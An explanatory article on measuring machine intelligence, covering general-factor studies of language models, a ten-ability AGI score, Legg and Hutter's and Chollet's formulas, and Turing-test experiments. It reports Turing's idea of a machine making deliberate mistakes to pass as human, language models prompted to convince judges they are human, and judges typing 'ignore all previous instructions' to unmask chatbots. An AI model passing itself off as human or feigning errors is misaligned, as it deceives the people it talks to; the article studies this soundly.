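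Some of the difference from people comes from the tests themselves. Language models do not get tired, so they can answer hundreds of questions per test, and longer tests contain less random error. When Ilić and Gignac kept only their six shortest tests, the average correlation fell to 0.63. Their tests were also fairly similar to one another and included none of the spatial puzzles that are common in test batteries for people.

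A more serious difficulty is that models are not a random sample of any population. If we tested children aged four to sixteen, the older ones would do better at almost everything, and a strong general factor would appear that mostly reflected age. Spearman corrected his school rankings for this. Release date has a similar effect in language models, since newer ones are usually trained with more computing power and data. When Krakauer removed the time trend from the scores, the general factor fell from 90 to 77 percent. That is still large, but models released in the same month may also differ greatly in size and cost. In Ilić and Gignac's sample, the general factor correlated 0.54 with the number of weights in the model.

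Shared training could produce much of what remains. Developers train on heavily overlapping collections of web text that mix law, history and arithmetic. Training a bigger model for longer on this mixture will improve its scores in all three subjects, even if the model learns them separately. This is close to Thomson's explanation, with passages of text in place of bonds. Developers also work to raise their scores on the same well-known benchmarks, and many public models are adaptations of a few originals. Ilić and Gignac removed near-duplicates partly by comparing names, so their 591 models probably still include many that are closely related.

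The human grouping of abilities did not fit AI models well. Ilić and Gignac expected their tests to fall into four groups from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll scheme, under a general factor. That statistical structure produced impossible values, and they ended up with a general factor plus one combined group for knowledge and reading. This suggests that even the first stage of the invariance check might fail, but the study did not test invariance directly, which would require people and AI models to take the same tests. Ilić and Gignac leave open whether their factor reflects intelligence or achievement, meaning mastery of what a model has been taught.

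The factor may not be stable either. Krakauer found that it accounted for 92 percent of the variance on four benchmarks among models from 2023 and early 2024. The share fell to 64 percent after reasoning models arrived, though that figure is based on only four models.

Factor analysis also misses any ability that every model completely lacks. It works on differences between test-takers, and scores on that ability do not vary, so they have no effect on the factor. A set of models could therefore have an almost perfect general factor and still share a serious weakness.

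### Scoring machines on ten human abilities

One way to find such weaknesses is to test each human ability separately. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) define AGI as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of a well-educated adult. They take ten broad abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll scheme and make each worth 10 percent of the score, with 100 percent meaning AGI. Each ability has its own list of tasks, such as mentally folding a flat shape into a cube or recalling the plot of a film seen last weekend. People grade the systems by hand, using the best tests they can find rather than a fixed set of questions.

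| Ability (maximum 10) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

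Both OpenAI models scored zero for storing new long-term memories. GPT-5 also scored zero for visual reasoning and for avoiding invented facts. In August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues' website still listed scores only for these two models, so the 2025 score of 57 percent is a poor guide to the systems of late 2026.

The method avoids one of the mistakes described above because it does not infer a machine's memory from its skill at mathematics. Hendrycks and colleagues also warn that developers may train on questions like those in the tests, and they advise graders to reword the questions. But the total score depends on choices that the evidence does not settle. For example, the areas are weighted equally, so reaction speed and other simple kinds of quickness count as much as all of reasoning. A perfect score also requires mastery of every area, from calculus to musical judgment. Presumably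 many well-educated adults would not meet this standard, even though it is named after them.

Adding up the ten scores lets strength in one ability make up for the absence of another. Hendrycks and colleagues concede that a system could score 90 percent overall and still have a kind of amnesia, and they recommend publishing the whole profile of scores. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) replaces the simple average with a measure that penalises imbalance by combining many ways of averaging, some of which give much more weight to the lowest scores. GPT-5's result then drops from 57 percent to about 24 percent. The model's answers are the same in both cases, so the drop comes entirely from a decision about how much one ability can compensate for another.

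People disagree in a similar way about what should count as having an ability. GPT-5 can take in a very long text at once, so its users can paste in notes from last week, which often serve as a memory. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and give no credit for them, because they are inefficient and break down over weeks of accumulated work. An employer might reasonably give credit if the job gets done. The Cattell-Horn-Carroll scheme cannot settle this disagreement, because psychologists built it from differences between people, and nobody they tested had a mind that worked like GPT-5.

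## Can a formula define intelligence for any machine?

Human abilities are an awkward standard for machines, so some researchers have tried to define intelligence without mentioning people. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) defined it as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They turned that definition into an equation meant to cover humans, flies and chess computers. In 2019 François Chollet, then at Google, published a rival formula that scores how efficiently a system learns. Nobody can calculate either score exactly, and the two formulas can rank the same pair of systems in opposite orders.

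### Reward in every possible environment

Legg and Hutter imagine an agent and an environment taking turns. The environment sends the agent an observation and a reward, which is a number from 0 to 1, and the agent replies with an action. In one of their examples, the agent guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads, sees the result, and wins the coins if it was right. The agent needs no language, because it can discover the goal from the rewards, as a dog does in training. Its universal intelligence is

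*Υ*(*π*) = Σ 2^(−*K*(*μ*)) × *V*(*π*, *μ*)

- *π* is the agent and *Υ*(*π*), the Greek letter upsilon, is its score.
- *μ* is one environment. The sum (Σ) runs over every environment that a computer could simulate and whose rewards never total more than 1.
- *V*(*π*, *μ*) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment.
- *K*(*μ*) is the environment's complexity, meaning the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it on some chosen computer, the reference machine.
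- 2^(−*K*(*μ*)) is the environment's weight, which halves with every extra bit of complexity.

There are infinitely many environments, so they cannot all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter give simple ones more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle that the simplest explanation of the evidence is the best bet. Intelligence tests already rely on this principle. Asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8, most people say 10, although the formula 2*k*⁴ − 20*k*³ + 70*k*² − 98*k* + 48 also fits the four numbers and gives 58 next. An agent that expects simple patterns will tend to do well if simple environments carry most of the weight. However, *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects the appeal to Occam's razor as a basis for defining intelligence.

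Suppose there were only two environments, each with two buttons. The repeat game rewards the agent for pressing the same button as last time, and the switch game rewards it for pressing the other one. The available reward halves each turn (1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on), so the total never exceeds 1. On the reference machine, the repeat game has a complexity of 2 and the switch game a complexity of 5, which gives them weights of 1/4 and 1/32. An agent that always presses the same button gets 1 in the repeat game and nothing in the switch game, so it scores 1/4, or 0.25. An agent that always alternates scores 1/32, or about 0.03. A third agent starts by repeating and changes to alternating if its first press gets no reward. It misses only the first reward in the switch game, so it scores about 0.27.

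The formula therefore rewards adaptability but gives very little credit for mastering one complicated task. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, would earn a high reward at chess, but chess has a tiny weight and Deep Blue can do nothing else. Legg and Hutter show that it would score below a crude learner that keeps a table of which actions have earned rewards. They did not know how people would score, and wondered whether some learning algorithms might do better, since much of the human brain is specialised for processing sensory information.

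### The choice of reference machine

A different reference machine could use a programming language with a short built-in command for "not the same as last time". If the switch game has a complexity of 2 on this machine and the repeat game a complexity of 5, the alternating agent scores 0.25 and the repeating agent 0.03, which reverses their ranking even though neither agent has changed.

A theorem limits how much complexity can vary from one machine to another. Any general-purpose computer can imitate any other by running a translation program, so changing the machine adds at most the length of the translator to the shortest program. For a random string of a trillion digits, a few thousand extra bits hardly matter. But complexity is an exponent in Legg and Hutter's formula, so a difference of 10 bits changes a weight by a factor of about 1,000. Legg and Hutter acknowledged that rankings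 could change, but expected the effect to be small for highly intelligent machines if the reference machine was simple.

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed how large the effect can be. They studied AIXI, an ideal agent Hutter had invented earlier, which by definition gets the highest possible score. AIXI starts with a prior that weights each environment by its simplicity, and takes the action with the highest expected reward across the environments consistent with what it has observed. Leike and Hutter built a reference machine that gives a large weight to an environment that behaves normally as long as the agent follows a fixed routine, but never gives any reward again once the agent deviates. AIXI then keeps to the routine as long as it expects even a small reward from it, so it never discovers that deviating would not have ended its rewards.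 In a task of predicting binary digits, it could get stuck at one right answer in three, which is worse than guessing at random.

The measure is as easy to rig as the agent. If 99.9 percent of the weight is on an environment in which one first move brings full reward forever and the other brings none, every agent scores either above 0.999 or below 0.001, depending on its first move. Leike and Hutter proved that any agent a computer can run, including one that does nothing, gets almost the highest possible score with some reference machine. They concluded that the measure is "entirely subjective".

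These machines are contrived, but nobody has found a satisfactory way to say which machines would be natural choices. In 2010, Markus Müller tried to rank machines by how easily they imitate one another, and found that the calculation has no stable solution. Requiring a short translator to some standard machine only moves the problem to the choice of standard. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) notes that AIXI's failures become less serious if it also explores. Exploring would help the agent discover that a threat is empty, but its score, and every other agent's, would still depend on the reference machine.

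### Attempts to build a test

Even if everyone agreed on a reference machine, nobody could calculate a score. To be sure that a program is the shortest one for an environment, a tester would have to rule out every shorter one, but no general method can tell which of those will ever stop. This is the halting problem, which *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011) gives as the reason universal intelligence is incomputable. Legg and Hutter reply that a definition need not be a test. Mathematicians define a random sequence as one with no pattern of any kind, although they can only check for some patterns.

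José Hernández-Orallo and Neus Minaya-Collado published the earliest usable test of this type, the C-test, in 1998, before Legg and Hutter's formula. It grades letter sequences by a measure of complexity that can be computed because it also counts running time. The sequence *a, d, g, j* has complexity 9 and continues with *m*, while *c, a, b, d, b, c, c, e, c, d* has complexity 14 and continues with *d*. Legg and Hutter's main criticism was that the test-taker only has to observe, not act or explore.

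*Measuring universal intelligence* (Hernández-Orallo and Dowe, 2010) proposed an interactive test for any biological or artificial system. They called it "anytime" because the tester could stop whenever they liked. The test should quickly find the subject's approximate level and improve that estimate the longer it runs, according to *Anytime Universal Intelligence*, the anYnt project's website.

In 2011 a team that included both researchers used small artificial environments to compare people with Q-learning, a simple algorithm that keeps a table of each action's estimated reward. People did no better than the algorithm. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, suspected that the simple random patterns in these environments suited algorithms better than people. They may be right, but the main evidence that the environments were unsuitable was that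 people did poorly in them, which makes this an awkward defence of a universal measure.

Legg and Veness built their own approximation by generating random programs in a language with a handful of commands and using each program as an environment. Long programs are less likely to come up, so the sampling gives shorter ones more weight. They discarded programs that ran too long, and tested most agents on 10,000 samples. With 100,000 turns in each environment, the agents finished in the expected order. An agent that acted at random scored zero, the Q-learning agents scored higher, and a cut-down version of AIXI scored highest, though it learned slowly and needed long trials. Small changes to the reference machine made little difference. These results are encouraging, but they show only that one simple machine gives sensible rankings of a few simple agents.

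### Chollet's formula

In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) objected to measuring intelligence by skill, because developers can raise a system's skill with built-in knowledge or training data. For example, a program could store recorded video game situations with a good action for each, then handle each situation it meets by looking up the most similar one on record. With unlimited recordings, it could master any video game, yet it would have almost no ability to deal with anything new.

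Chollet attributes intelligence to the process that produces a skill. An engineer uses intelligence to write a chess program by hand, but the program itself is "no more intelligent than the ink and paper" of a written proof. Chollet therefore defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skills over a range of tasks, given what it knew beforehand, how much experience it had and how much the tasks required it to generalise.

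To use the formula, someone has to choose the range of tasks, which Chollet calls the scope. For each task, that person also sets *θ*, the level of skill that counts as success, and *ω*, the value of reaching it.

The remaining quantities describe how much of a solution the system got from each source. *S* is the shortest program that reaches the required skill, and *H*(*S*) is its length in bits. *H* is the same kind of complexity as Legg and Hutter's *K*. *H*(*S* | *X*) is the length of the shortest program that produces *S* with the help of *X*. If *S* is 100 bits long and *X* supplies 20 of them, *H*(*S* | *X*) is 80.

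The priors, *P*, are the share of the solution that the system already contains before training:

*P* = [*H*(*S*) − *H*(*S* | system at start)] / *H*(*S*)

Experience, *E*, adds up the useful new information on offer at each step *t* of training:

*E* = Σ [*H*(*S* | system at *t*) − *H*(*S* | system at *t*, data at *t*)] / *H*(*S*)

A lesson the system has already learned adds nothing to *E*. If a slow learner needs the same lesson fifty times, all fifty count, so *E* can exceed 1.

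Generalisation difficulty, *GD*, compares the solution with *R*, the shortest program that would have performed perfectly during training:

*GD* = *H*(*S* | *R*, system at start) / *H*(*S*)

This is the share of the solution that neither *R* nor the system's initial knowledge supplies. (Chollet's text describes it as the share that they explain, but the formula gives the share left over.) The share is near zero if the simplest solution to the training examples also works in the test. Suppose the training examples label −0.75 "false" and 0.15 "true". The simplest rule is that positive numbers are true and negative numbers are false, but it fails if the correct label for −0.1 in the test is "true". Copying the label of the nearest example would have worked, but that requires storing all the examples. Legg and Hutter's measure rewards agents for favoring simple explanations, whereas Chollet's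 gives no credit for tasks on which the simplest fit to past examples is enough.

The full definition is

*I* = average over tasks in the scope of [*ω* × *θ* × Σ Prob(*C*) × *GD* / (*P* + *E*)]

Here *C* is a curriculum, the sequence of situations, responses and feedback that the system goes through in training, and Prob(*C*) is its probability. The sum includes only curricula that lead to success, so a system that succeeds half the time gets about half the credit. Chollet also gives a version that uses the highest skill the system can reach instead of a fixed threshold.

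Suppose two systems learn a card game and end up equally good at it, but system A needs 20 games and system B needs 2,000. Let both have *P* = 0.2 and *GD* = 0.5, and set *ω* and *θ* to 1. If *E* is 0.3 for A and 4.8 for B, A scores 0.5 / (0.2 + 0.3) = 1 and B scores 0.5 / (0.2 + 4.8) = 0.1, even though both would do equally well on a test of how well they play. In practice, 2,000 games would probably cover more of the situations in the test, which would lower B's *GD* and therefore its score.

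### Two rankings of the same systems

Suppose a machine had a list of what AIXI would do in every possible situation over its first million turns, and simply looked up each action. Leike and Hutter point out that an agent can come as close as one likes to the top universal intelligence score by memorising enough of AIXI's actions. Legg and Hutter accept this and say they don't care whether an agent uses a clever algorithm or an absurdly large table. The table would score almost nothing on Chollet's formula, because it contains its solutions from the start. A system that began with no knowledge but mastered each new game after a few tries would beat the table on Chollet's measure, but could lose to it on Legg and Hutter's because it would miss rewards while learning.

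Universal intelligence partly reflects how quickly a system learns, since a slow learner also misses rewards. But it ignores computing power and memory. Legg and Hutter argue that a rat with human-level abilities would not be more intelligent than a human just because its brain was smaller. Chollet's formula also leaves out computing time and energy, although he suggests adding them where they matter. Nor does a system score higher for knowledge it already has. An experienced surgeon would not score higher than a student who learns equally quickly, even though most patients would prefer the surgeon. Aguilera Briones argues that rival definitions of AGI measure different quantities rather than giving competing estimates of one quantity, and the same seems true of these two formulas.

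### Can a formula avoid the human standard?

Some critics reject universal intelligence because of the no-free-lunch theorems, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997. These state that any two optimisation methods perform equally well when averaged over all possible problems. Predicting the third of three coin tosses from the first two shows why. There are eight possible sequences, and whatever the first two tosses are, one sequence continues with heads and one with tails. Every prediction rule, such as "same as last time", is therefore right in four of the eight cases.

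The theorems assume that every problem counts equally, and Legg and Hutter reply that their formula gives environments different weights. This answers the objection as stated, since some agents do score higher than others. But the advantage comes from the weights, which depend on the reference machine. Chollet uses the same theorems to argue that no system can learn from data without making assumptions, so intelligence is always relative to some range of tasks.

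Chollet therefore thinks that an absolute scale of intelligence is a mistake and that a human frame of reference is "necessary". People are more specialised than they realise. They are very good at finding a short route through a few points on a map, but worse than a very simple rule of thumb at finding the longest one. Chollet recommends testing machines on tasks that matter to humans. The tests should assume only knowledge that infants seem to be born with or soon acquire, such as the fact that objects persist and that some objects pursue goals.

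Legg and Hutter wanted to avoid any bias towards humans, but it is hard to choose a reference machine without reintroducing some. Legg and Veness suggest that a complex reference machine should resemble the real world, so that environments are weighted by how often agents would meet them. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) observes that nobody would want to ride in a car driven by AIXI, because systems that start with knowledge of the Earth would do better here. Adjusting the measure to life on Earth would make it more useful but no longer universal.

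### Measuring what a large model already knows

Chollet's formula also depends on shortest programs, so its values are impossible to compute. Gurevich (2024), in *On a measure of intelligence*, adds that no computer program can even estimate the lengths of these shortest programs to within a fixed margin of error. The formula's values can also change greatly with the choice of programming language. If *GD* is 1 / 100 in one language, and another language makes every shortest program a million bits longer, the fraction becomes 1,000,001 / 1,000,100, or almost 1. The same task would then appear to need almost the maximum amount of generalisation instead of very little. Choosing one language with little built-in information would avoid such large changes, but it would not make the values computable.

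Chollet admits that measuring prior knowledge in full would generally be impractical, and advises comparing only systems that start with similar knowledge. This comparison is hard to make for large language models. If the system being measured is the model that users talk to, everything it learned from the web counts as priors. If the system is the training algorithm, the web text counts as experience, and the finished model is a skill program with no intelligence of its own in Chollet's sense. In both cases, the formula counts only information relevant to the task, and nobody knows how to pick that out from a large part of the web, even when developers disclose the text.

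Gurevich concludes that the mathematics is not important to Chollet's approach, and that learning efficiency is at least one sign of intelligence. The computer scientist Leslie Valiant was more doubtful, and asked in a reply to Gurevich what real-world phenomenon Chollet's model corresponds to. One answer is the difference between people who learn quickly and people who do not, which teachers notice without any formula. That makes the idea worth testing, but tests will have to use rough substitutes for *P* and *E*, such as the number of examples a system has seen.

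### Does efficiency matter if skill is cheap?

A company that wants its invoices processed has little reason to care how many invoices the system practised on. Chollet agrees that skill is the right thing to measure when a task is the end goal and its requirements are fully known. Skill is also getting cheaper. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues, 2026) reports that the cost of a high score on the first of the ARC-AGI puzzle tests, which Chollet based on his definition of intelligence, fell from about $4,500 to $12 per puzzle in a year. If developers can buy any skill they want at a low price, a measure that penalises them for doing so may seem to punish success.

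But developers can train a system in a skill only if they know the skill will be needed and have the data to teach it. Chollet's argument applies to situations that nobody planned for, such as a household robot coming across an appliance its makers had never seen. A high score that took millions of examples is weak evidence that the robot will cope. Sometimes those examples don't exist. If only forty people have ever had a disease, a system that can learn from forty cases is more useful to doctors than one that needs a million.

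## What did Turing propose, and has a machine passed his test?

Legg and Hutter's formula and Chollet's both define intelligence exactly, but nobody can calculate either. In 1950 the British mathematician Alan Turing proposed a game instead of a definition, and anyone with two rooms and a teleprinter could play it. The game became known as the Turing test. In 2025 two researchers at the University of California, San Diego, reported that a language model had passed it, but people still disagree about machine intelligence much as they did before.

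### The imitation game

Turing (1950) opened *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* with the question "Can machines think?" and dropped it within a paragraph. He thought that relying on the ordinary use of "machine" and "think" would mean answering the question with something like a Gallup poll, which he considered absurd. He replaced the question with a related one in clearer words.

The replacement starts as a game for three people. An interrogator sits alone, puts typed questions to a man and a woman in another room, known only as X and Y, and then has to say which is which. The man tries to cause a mistake, so he may lie about the length of his hair. The woman tries to help, and her best strategy is probably to tell the truth, although the man can claim to be truthful too. Turing then asked whether the interrogator would "decide wrongly as often" if a machine took the man's part.

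Typed messages hide the players' looks and voices, so a machine is not at a disadvantage for lacking a human body. The interrogator can raise almost any subject. In Turing's sample dialogue, the player declines to write a sonnet, solves a small chess problem, and adds 34957 to 70764. After about thirty seconds it answers 105621, which is 100 too low. Turing did not comment on the error, but later in the paper he wrote that a machine playing the game would make mistakes on purpose, because perfect arithmetic would give it away.

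Turing saw that this made the game unfair to machines. A man pretending to be a computer would fail at once because of his slow, inaccurate arithmetic, and a machine might likewise think in its own way but imitate a person badly. He called this objection very strong, but said it need not trouble anyone if a machine did succeed. He was therefore offering a sufficient condition for thinking, so a machine that failed might still think. In a 1952 radio discussion, according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, he said he did not want to define thinking.

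Scholars still argue over whether the machine that replaces the man must pass for a woman, as the man had to, or just for a human. Later in the paper, Turing has a man as the other player, and most researchers since have asked the machine to imitate a human of either sex.

### Why 70 percent was not the pass mark

Turing also predicted that in about fifty years a computer with storage for a billion binary digits (about 125 megabytes) would play so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 percent chance of making the right identification after five minutes of questioning. Many people have taken this prediction as the test's rule, so that a machine passes if it fools 30 percent of its judges.

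However, Turing had already stated his criterion, which was that a machine should fool judges as often as they are fooled in the game with the man and the woman. If judges of that game are wrong half the time, a machine that fools them 30 percent of the time fulfills his forecast without passing the test. This reading fits his remark in 1952 that a machine would need at least a hundred years to pass, which would be hard to explain if he had predicted in 1950 that one would pass by 2000.

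The five minutes also come from Turing's forecast. He set no time limit or number of rounds for the game itself, but he said in 1952 that the judges should not be experts on machines.

### Would success show that a machine thinks?

The neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson argued in 1949 that no machine would equal a brain until it could write a sonnet because of emotions it felt. Turing replied that we can't check whether other people feel anything either, and that we get by on "the polite convention that everyone thinks". He imagined an oral examination in which a machine has to defend its sonnet. The examiner asks whether "a spring day" would do as well as "a summer's day", and the machine answers that it wouldn't scan. The examiner then suggests "a winter's day", and the machine agrees that this scans but says nobody wants to be compared to one. Turing thought that if a machine could sustain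 answers like these, Jefferson would no longer call it "an easy contrivance".

The philosopher John Searle argued that a machine could pass Turing's test without understanding the conversation. In his Chinese room thought experiment, Searle (1980) imagined himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing, which he can't read, and rules in English that tell him which Chinese symbols to pass out in return for the symbols that come in. If the rules are good enough, people outside will take his answers for those of a native speaker, yet he doesn't understand a word. In Searle's view, a computer is in the same position because it also does nothing but apply rules to symbols.

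Critics usually reply that Searle is only a component, like a nerve cell in a brain, and that the whole system of man, rules and paper understands Chinese. Searle answered that he could memorise the rules, leave the room and still not understand Chinese. His critics say that he would then be running a system that understands it, even though he does not. A longer or cleverer conversation can't settle this dispute, because both sides accept that the room's answers would be as good as a native speaker's.

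In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, Block described a simpler machine, related to the look-up tables in the last section. A very large team writes out every typed conversation of up to an hour in which one party's replies are sensible, perhaps by imagining what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. The machine finds a stored conversation that matches the one so far and types the next line. It could chat sensibly about anything for an hour, but Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster", since the programmers thought of every joke it makes. He compares it to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other, so that his brilliant play is no evidence of his own skill.

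Nobody could build Block's machine. If a judge has 10,000 possible remarks at each of twenty turns, the team must write 10⁸⁰ final replies, about one for every atom in the observable universe. A real machine that passes must therefore produce its replies some other way. This doesn't refute Block, who only wanted to show that intelligence cannot simply be the capacity to give sensible replies. An imaginary counterexample is enough for that, although the philosopher Hanoch Ben-Yami disagrees and argues in *Behaviorism and psychologism* that the fault lies in the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its inner workings. But because nobody could build the machine, the argument is weaker as an objection to treating a pass as evidence of intelligence. A milder form of it does apply to real systems, because a language model trained on a vast amount of human writing may partly be echoing the people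 who wrote it.

In 1990 the cognitive scientist Robert French argued that the game tests for human culture. He described islanders who have never seen anything fly except seagulls, and who test whether something can fly by checking whether they can tell it from a seagull on a radar screen. Helicopters and bats fail this test. French also thought that judges could always expose a machine that had not lived a human life. For example, they could ask how good a name "Flugblogs" would be for a breakfast cereal. People find the name unappetising because of associations they picked up without noticing.

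Turing had in effect conceded the point about seagulls, since he didn't treat failing the test as evidence that a machine can't think. French's claim about hidden associations looks weaker now than it did in 1990, because language models learn many of these associations from text without having the human experiences behind them. In the San Diego experiments described below, questions about human experiences were among the least effective ways to spot the machine.

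The judges may also be too easy to fool. In 1985 the philosopher Daniel Dennett defended the test, arguing that it is much harder than it looks. Because the judge can ask anything, he thought, nothing could win without being able to do countless other intelligent things. In an example he borrowed from the computer scientist Terry Winograd, a city council refuses demonstrators a permit because "they" advocated violence, or because "they" feared it. To tell who "they" are in each case, a reader needs to know something about councils and demonstrators. (Researchers later proposed sets of such sentences as a replacement for Turing's test.) Dennett assumed a judge who asks questions like this, and he warned against easier versions of the test.

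Diane Proudfoot, a philosopher at the University of Canterbury in New Zealand, thinks that most of these critics and defenders misread Turing as a behaviourist, someone who holds that thinking is just behaving in the right way. In *An Analysis of Turing's Criterion for 'Thinking'* (2022), she points out that the game tests the judge as much as the machine. If Turing had only wanted to examine the machine's behaviour, he could have given it a list of problems, with no rival player and no deception. She relies mainly on a 1948 report in which Turing called intelligence an "emotional concept" and wrote that whether we regard something as intelligent depends as much on our own state of mind and training as on the thing itself.

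Proudfoot reads Turing as treating intelligence like colour or beauty, which many philosophers define partly by how people respond to them. On this view, a computer thinks if, in the real world, it appears intelligent to an average interrogator in an unrestricted game. The words "in the real world" exclude Block's machine, a version of which Turing had discussed in the 1952 broadcast. Her reading fits the 1948 report well. It fits the game less well, because the judge has to say which player is human, who may not be the player who seems more intelligent. Turing also gave an ordinary reason for hiding the players, which was to separate intellect from looks.

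### From ELIZA to Eugene Goostman

In 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, described ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist. It was the first program to make people worry about gullible judges, though it was not built for Turing's game. Block explains that ELIZA searched each sentence for key words, which it ranked by importance. "Father" outranked "everybody", so "My father is afraid of everybody" triggered a stock question about fathers. The program also changed "you" to "I" and "me" to "you" so that it could turn a complaint into a question. It stored sentences containing "my" and returned to them when it found no key word. If these methods failed, it might ask, "Who is the psychiatrist here, you or me?"

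Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to ELIZA in private. But according to Block, people who set out to explore its limits were rarely fooled for long.

From 1991 to 2019, the Loebner Prize offered money for such programs every year. Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues report in *A Rigorous Turing Test* (2026) that the best entry each year won a bronze medal and several thousand dollars. A program that fooled half the judges in a three-player game would have won a silver medal and $25,000, and one that also passed a harder version with a robot body would have won a gold medal and $100,000. The organisers tried games of between 5 and 25 minutes, and never awarded either medal. At the first contest, which restricted each player to a single topic, three judges mistook a woman who knew a great deal about Shakespeare for a computer, one of them reasoning that no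 human would know so much.

In June 2014 the organisers of an event for the sixtieth anniversary of Turing's death announced that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman had passed his test. They used Turing's forecast as the pass mark, and Goostman had convinced 33 percent of the judges that it was human after five-minute conversations. Its developers presented it as a thirteen-year-old boy from Ukraine, which gave judges a reason to forgive weak English and patchy knowledge. Goostman arguably fulfilled Turing's forecast, fourteen years late and with the help of this persona, but it fooled well under half the judges.

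Large language models quickly changed the results. About 1.5 million people played an online game called "Human or Not?", in which they chatted with one partner for two minutes and then guessed whether it was a person or a bot. They recognised the bots only 60 percent of the time. In a similar five-minute game, judges took GPT-4 for a human 54 percent of the time.

The test is easier for the machine when the judge talks to only one partner, because the judge has no real person to compare it with. Language models had done badly in earlier three-player experiments. In one, judges identified ChatGPT-4 as the machine in nine games out of ten.

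### The San Diego experiments

Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen then ran the three-player game on a much larger scale. They posted their first results in March 2025 as *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, and published the work with an added experiment in 2026 as *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*.

They recruited 126 psychology undergraduates and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Each person played eight rounds, four as the judge and four as the human player, or witness. The judge had up to five minutes to question a person in one chat window and a machine in another. The judge then said which one they thought was human, how confident they were, and why. This produced 1,023 usable games, with a median of eight messages over about four minutes.

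The two main models were GPT-4.5 from OpenAI and LLaMa-3.1 from Meta, and Jones and Bergen added GPT-4o and ELIZA for comparison. The instructions told each language model that it was taking part in a Turing test and should convince the judge that it was human. Some also received the persona of a young, introverted person who knows internet culture and uses slang. Jones and Bergen had picked the persona and the two main models after trying five prompts on seven models. The table gives the share of games in which the judge chose the machine as the human.

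| Machine | Undergraduate judges | Prolific judges | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1 with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1 without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

A machine that nobody could tell from a person would score 50 percent, but so would any machine if the judges were just guessing. Judges picked the human over ELIZA about three times in four, which mattered because it showed they were paying at least some attention. GPT-4.5 with the persona scored well above 50 percent, so judges chose it more often than the real person.

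The results also show how easy the test would be if a machine passed whenever judges were right no more than 70 percent of the time. GPT-4.5 would have passed without its persona, because judges were right about it only 64 percent of the time. Even ELIZA would have come close with the Prolific judges, who were right about it 73 percent of the time.

The persona doubled GPT-4.5's score, which suggests a trick like pretending to be a Ukrainian boy. Jones and Bergen reply that every program needs instructions, and that a disguise can only prevent silly mistakes. To win most of its games, the model must seem more human than the people it plays against. They have a point, but nobody had coached those people, and Jones and Bergen admit that the human witnesses might have done equally well if they too had played an introverted nineteen-year-old who uses slang. Without the persona, the model scored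 low because it could not work out by itself how to seem human, even though it knew what it was supposed to do.

The judges made small talk in 61 percent of games and asked about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences in half. They tested knowledge or reasoning, as Turing had imagined, in only 12 percent. The most common reasons they gave for their verdicts were about style (27 percent), such as a typo, and how the conversation flowed (23 percent), though some said they could just tell.

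Judges did best when they typed nonsense or tried a standard trick for derailing chatbots, such as telling the witness to ignore all previous instructions. Few judges did this, and those who did may simply have been better judges. Verdicts also tended to be right when the judge had decided a witness was human because it didn't know something. The Loebner judge in 1991 had reasoned similarly when he or she counted a woman's knowledge of Shakespeare as evidence that she was a machine. Some judges thought ELIZA was human because it was sarcastic or rude, which they did not expect of an AI. Judges compare each witness with their idea of what people and machines are like, and a machine can fit their idea of a person better than many people do. Judges who knew a lot about language models or often used chatbots were no more accurate than others.

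Five minutes is short, so Jones and Bergen ran the game again with 205 new people from Prolific and games fixed at fifteen minutes. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so they used GPT-5 with the same persona. Over 396 games, judges picked the real human only 41 percent of the time against GPT-5 and 44 percent against LLaMa-3.1, but 83 percent of the time against ELIZA. GPT-5's lead over the human witnesses was borderline statistically significant, but it only needed to match them to pass.

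### An experiment that gave the opposite result

Jones and Bergen compared their machines' results with chance, whereas Turing had proposed comparing them with the results of men imitating women. Temtsin, Proudfoot and colleagues ran both versions of the game at the University of Canterbury, one with a machine and one with a man imitating a woman. They collected 37 usable games of each, with no time limit. The players sat in supervised rooms, practised with the chat program beforehand and took part only once. In the machine version, judges gave their verdicts by putting sticky notes marked "computer" and "human" on their two laptops.

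The machine, GPT-4-Turbo, failed badly by Turing's criterion. It fooled one of the 37 judges (3 percent), while the men fooled 21 of them (57 percent) in the game between a man and a woman.

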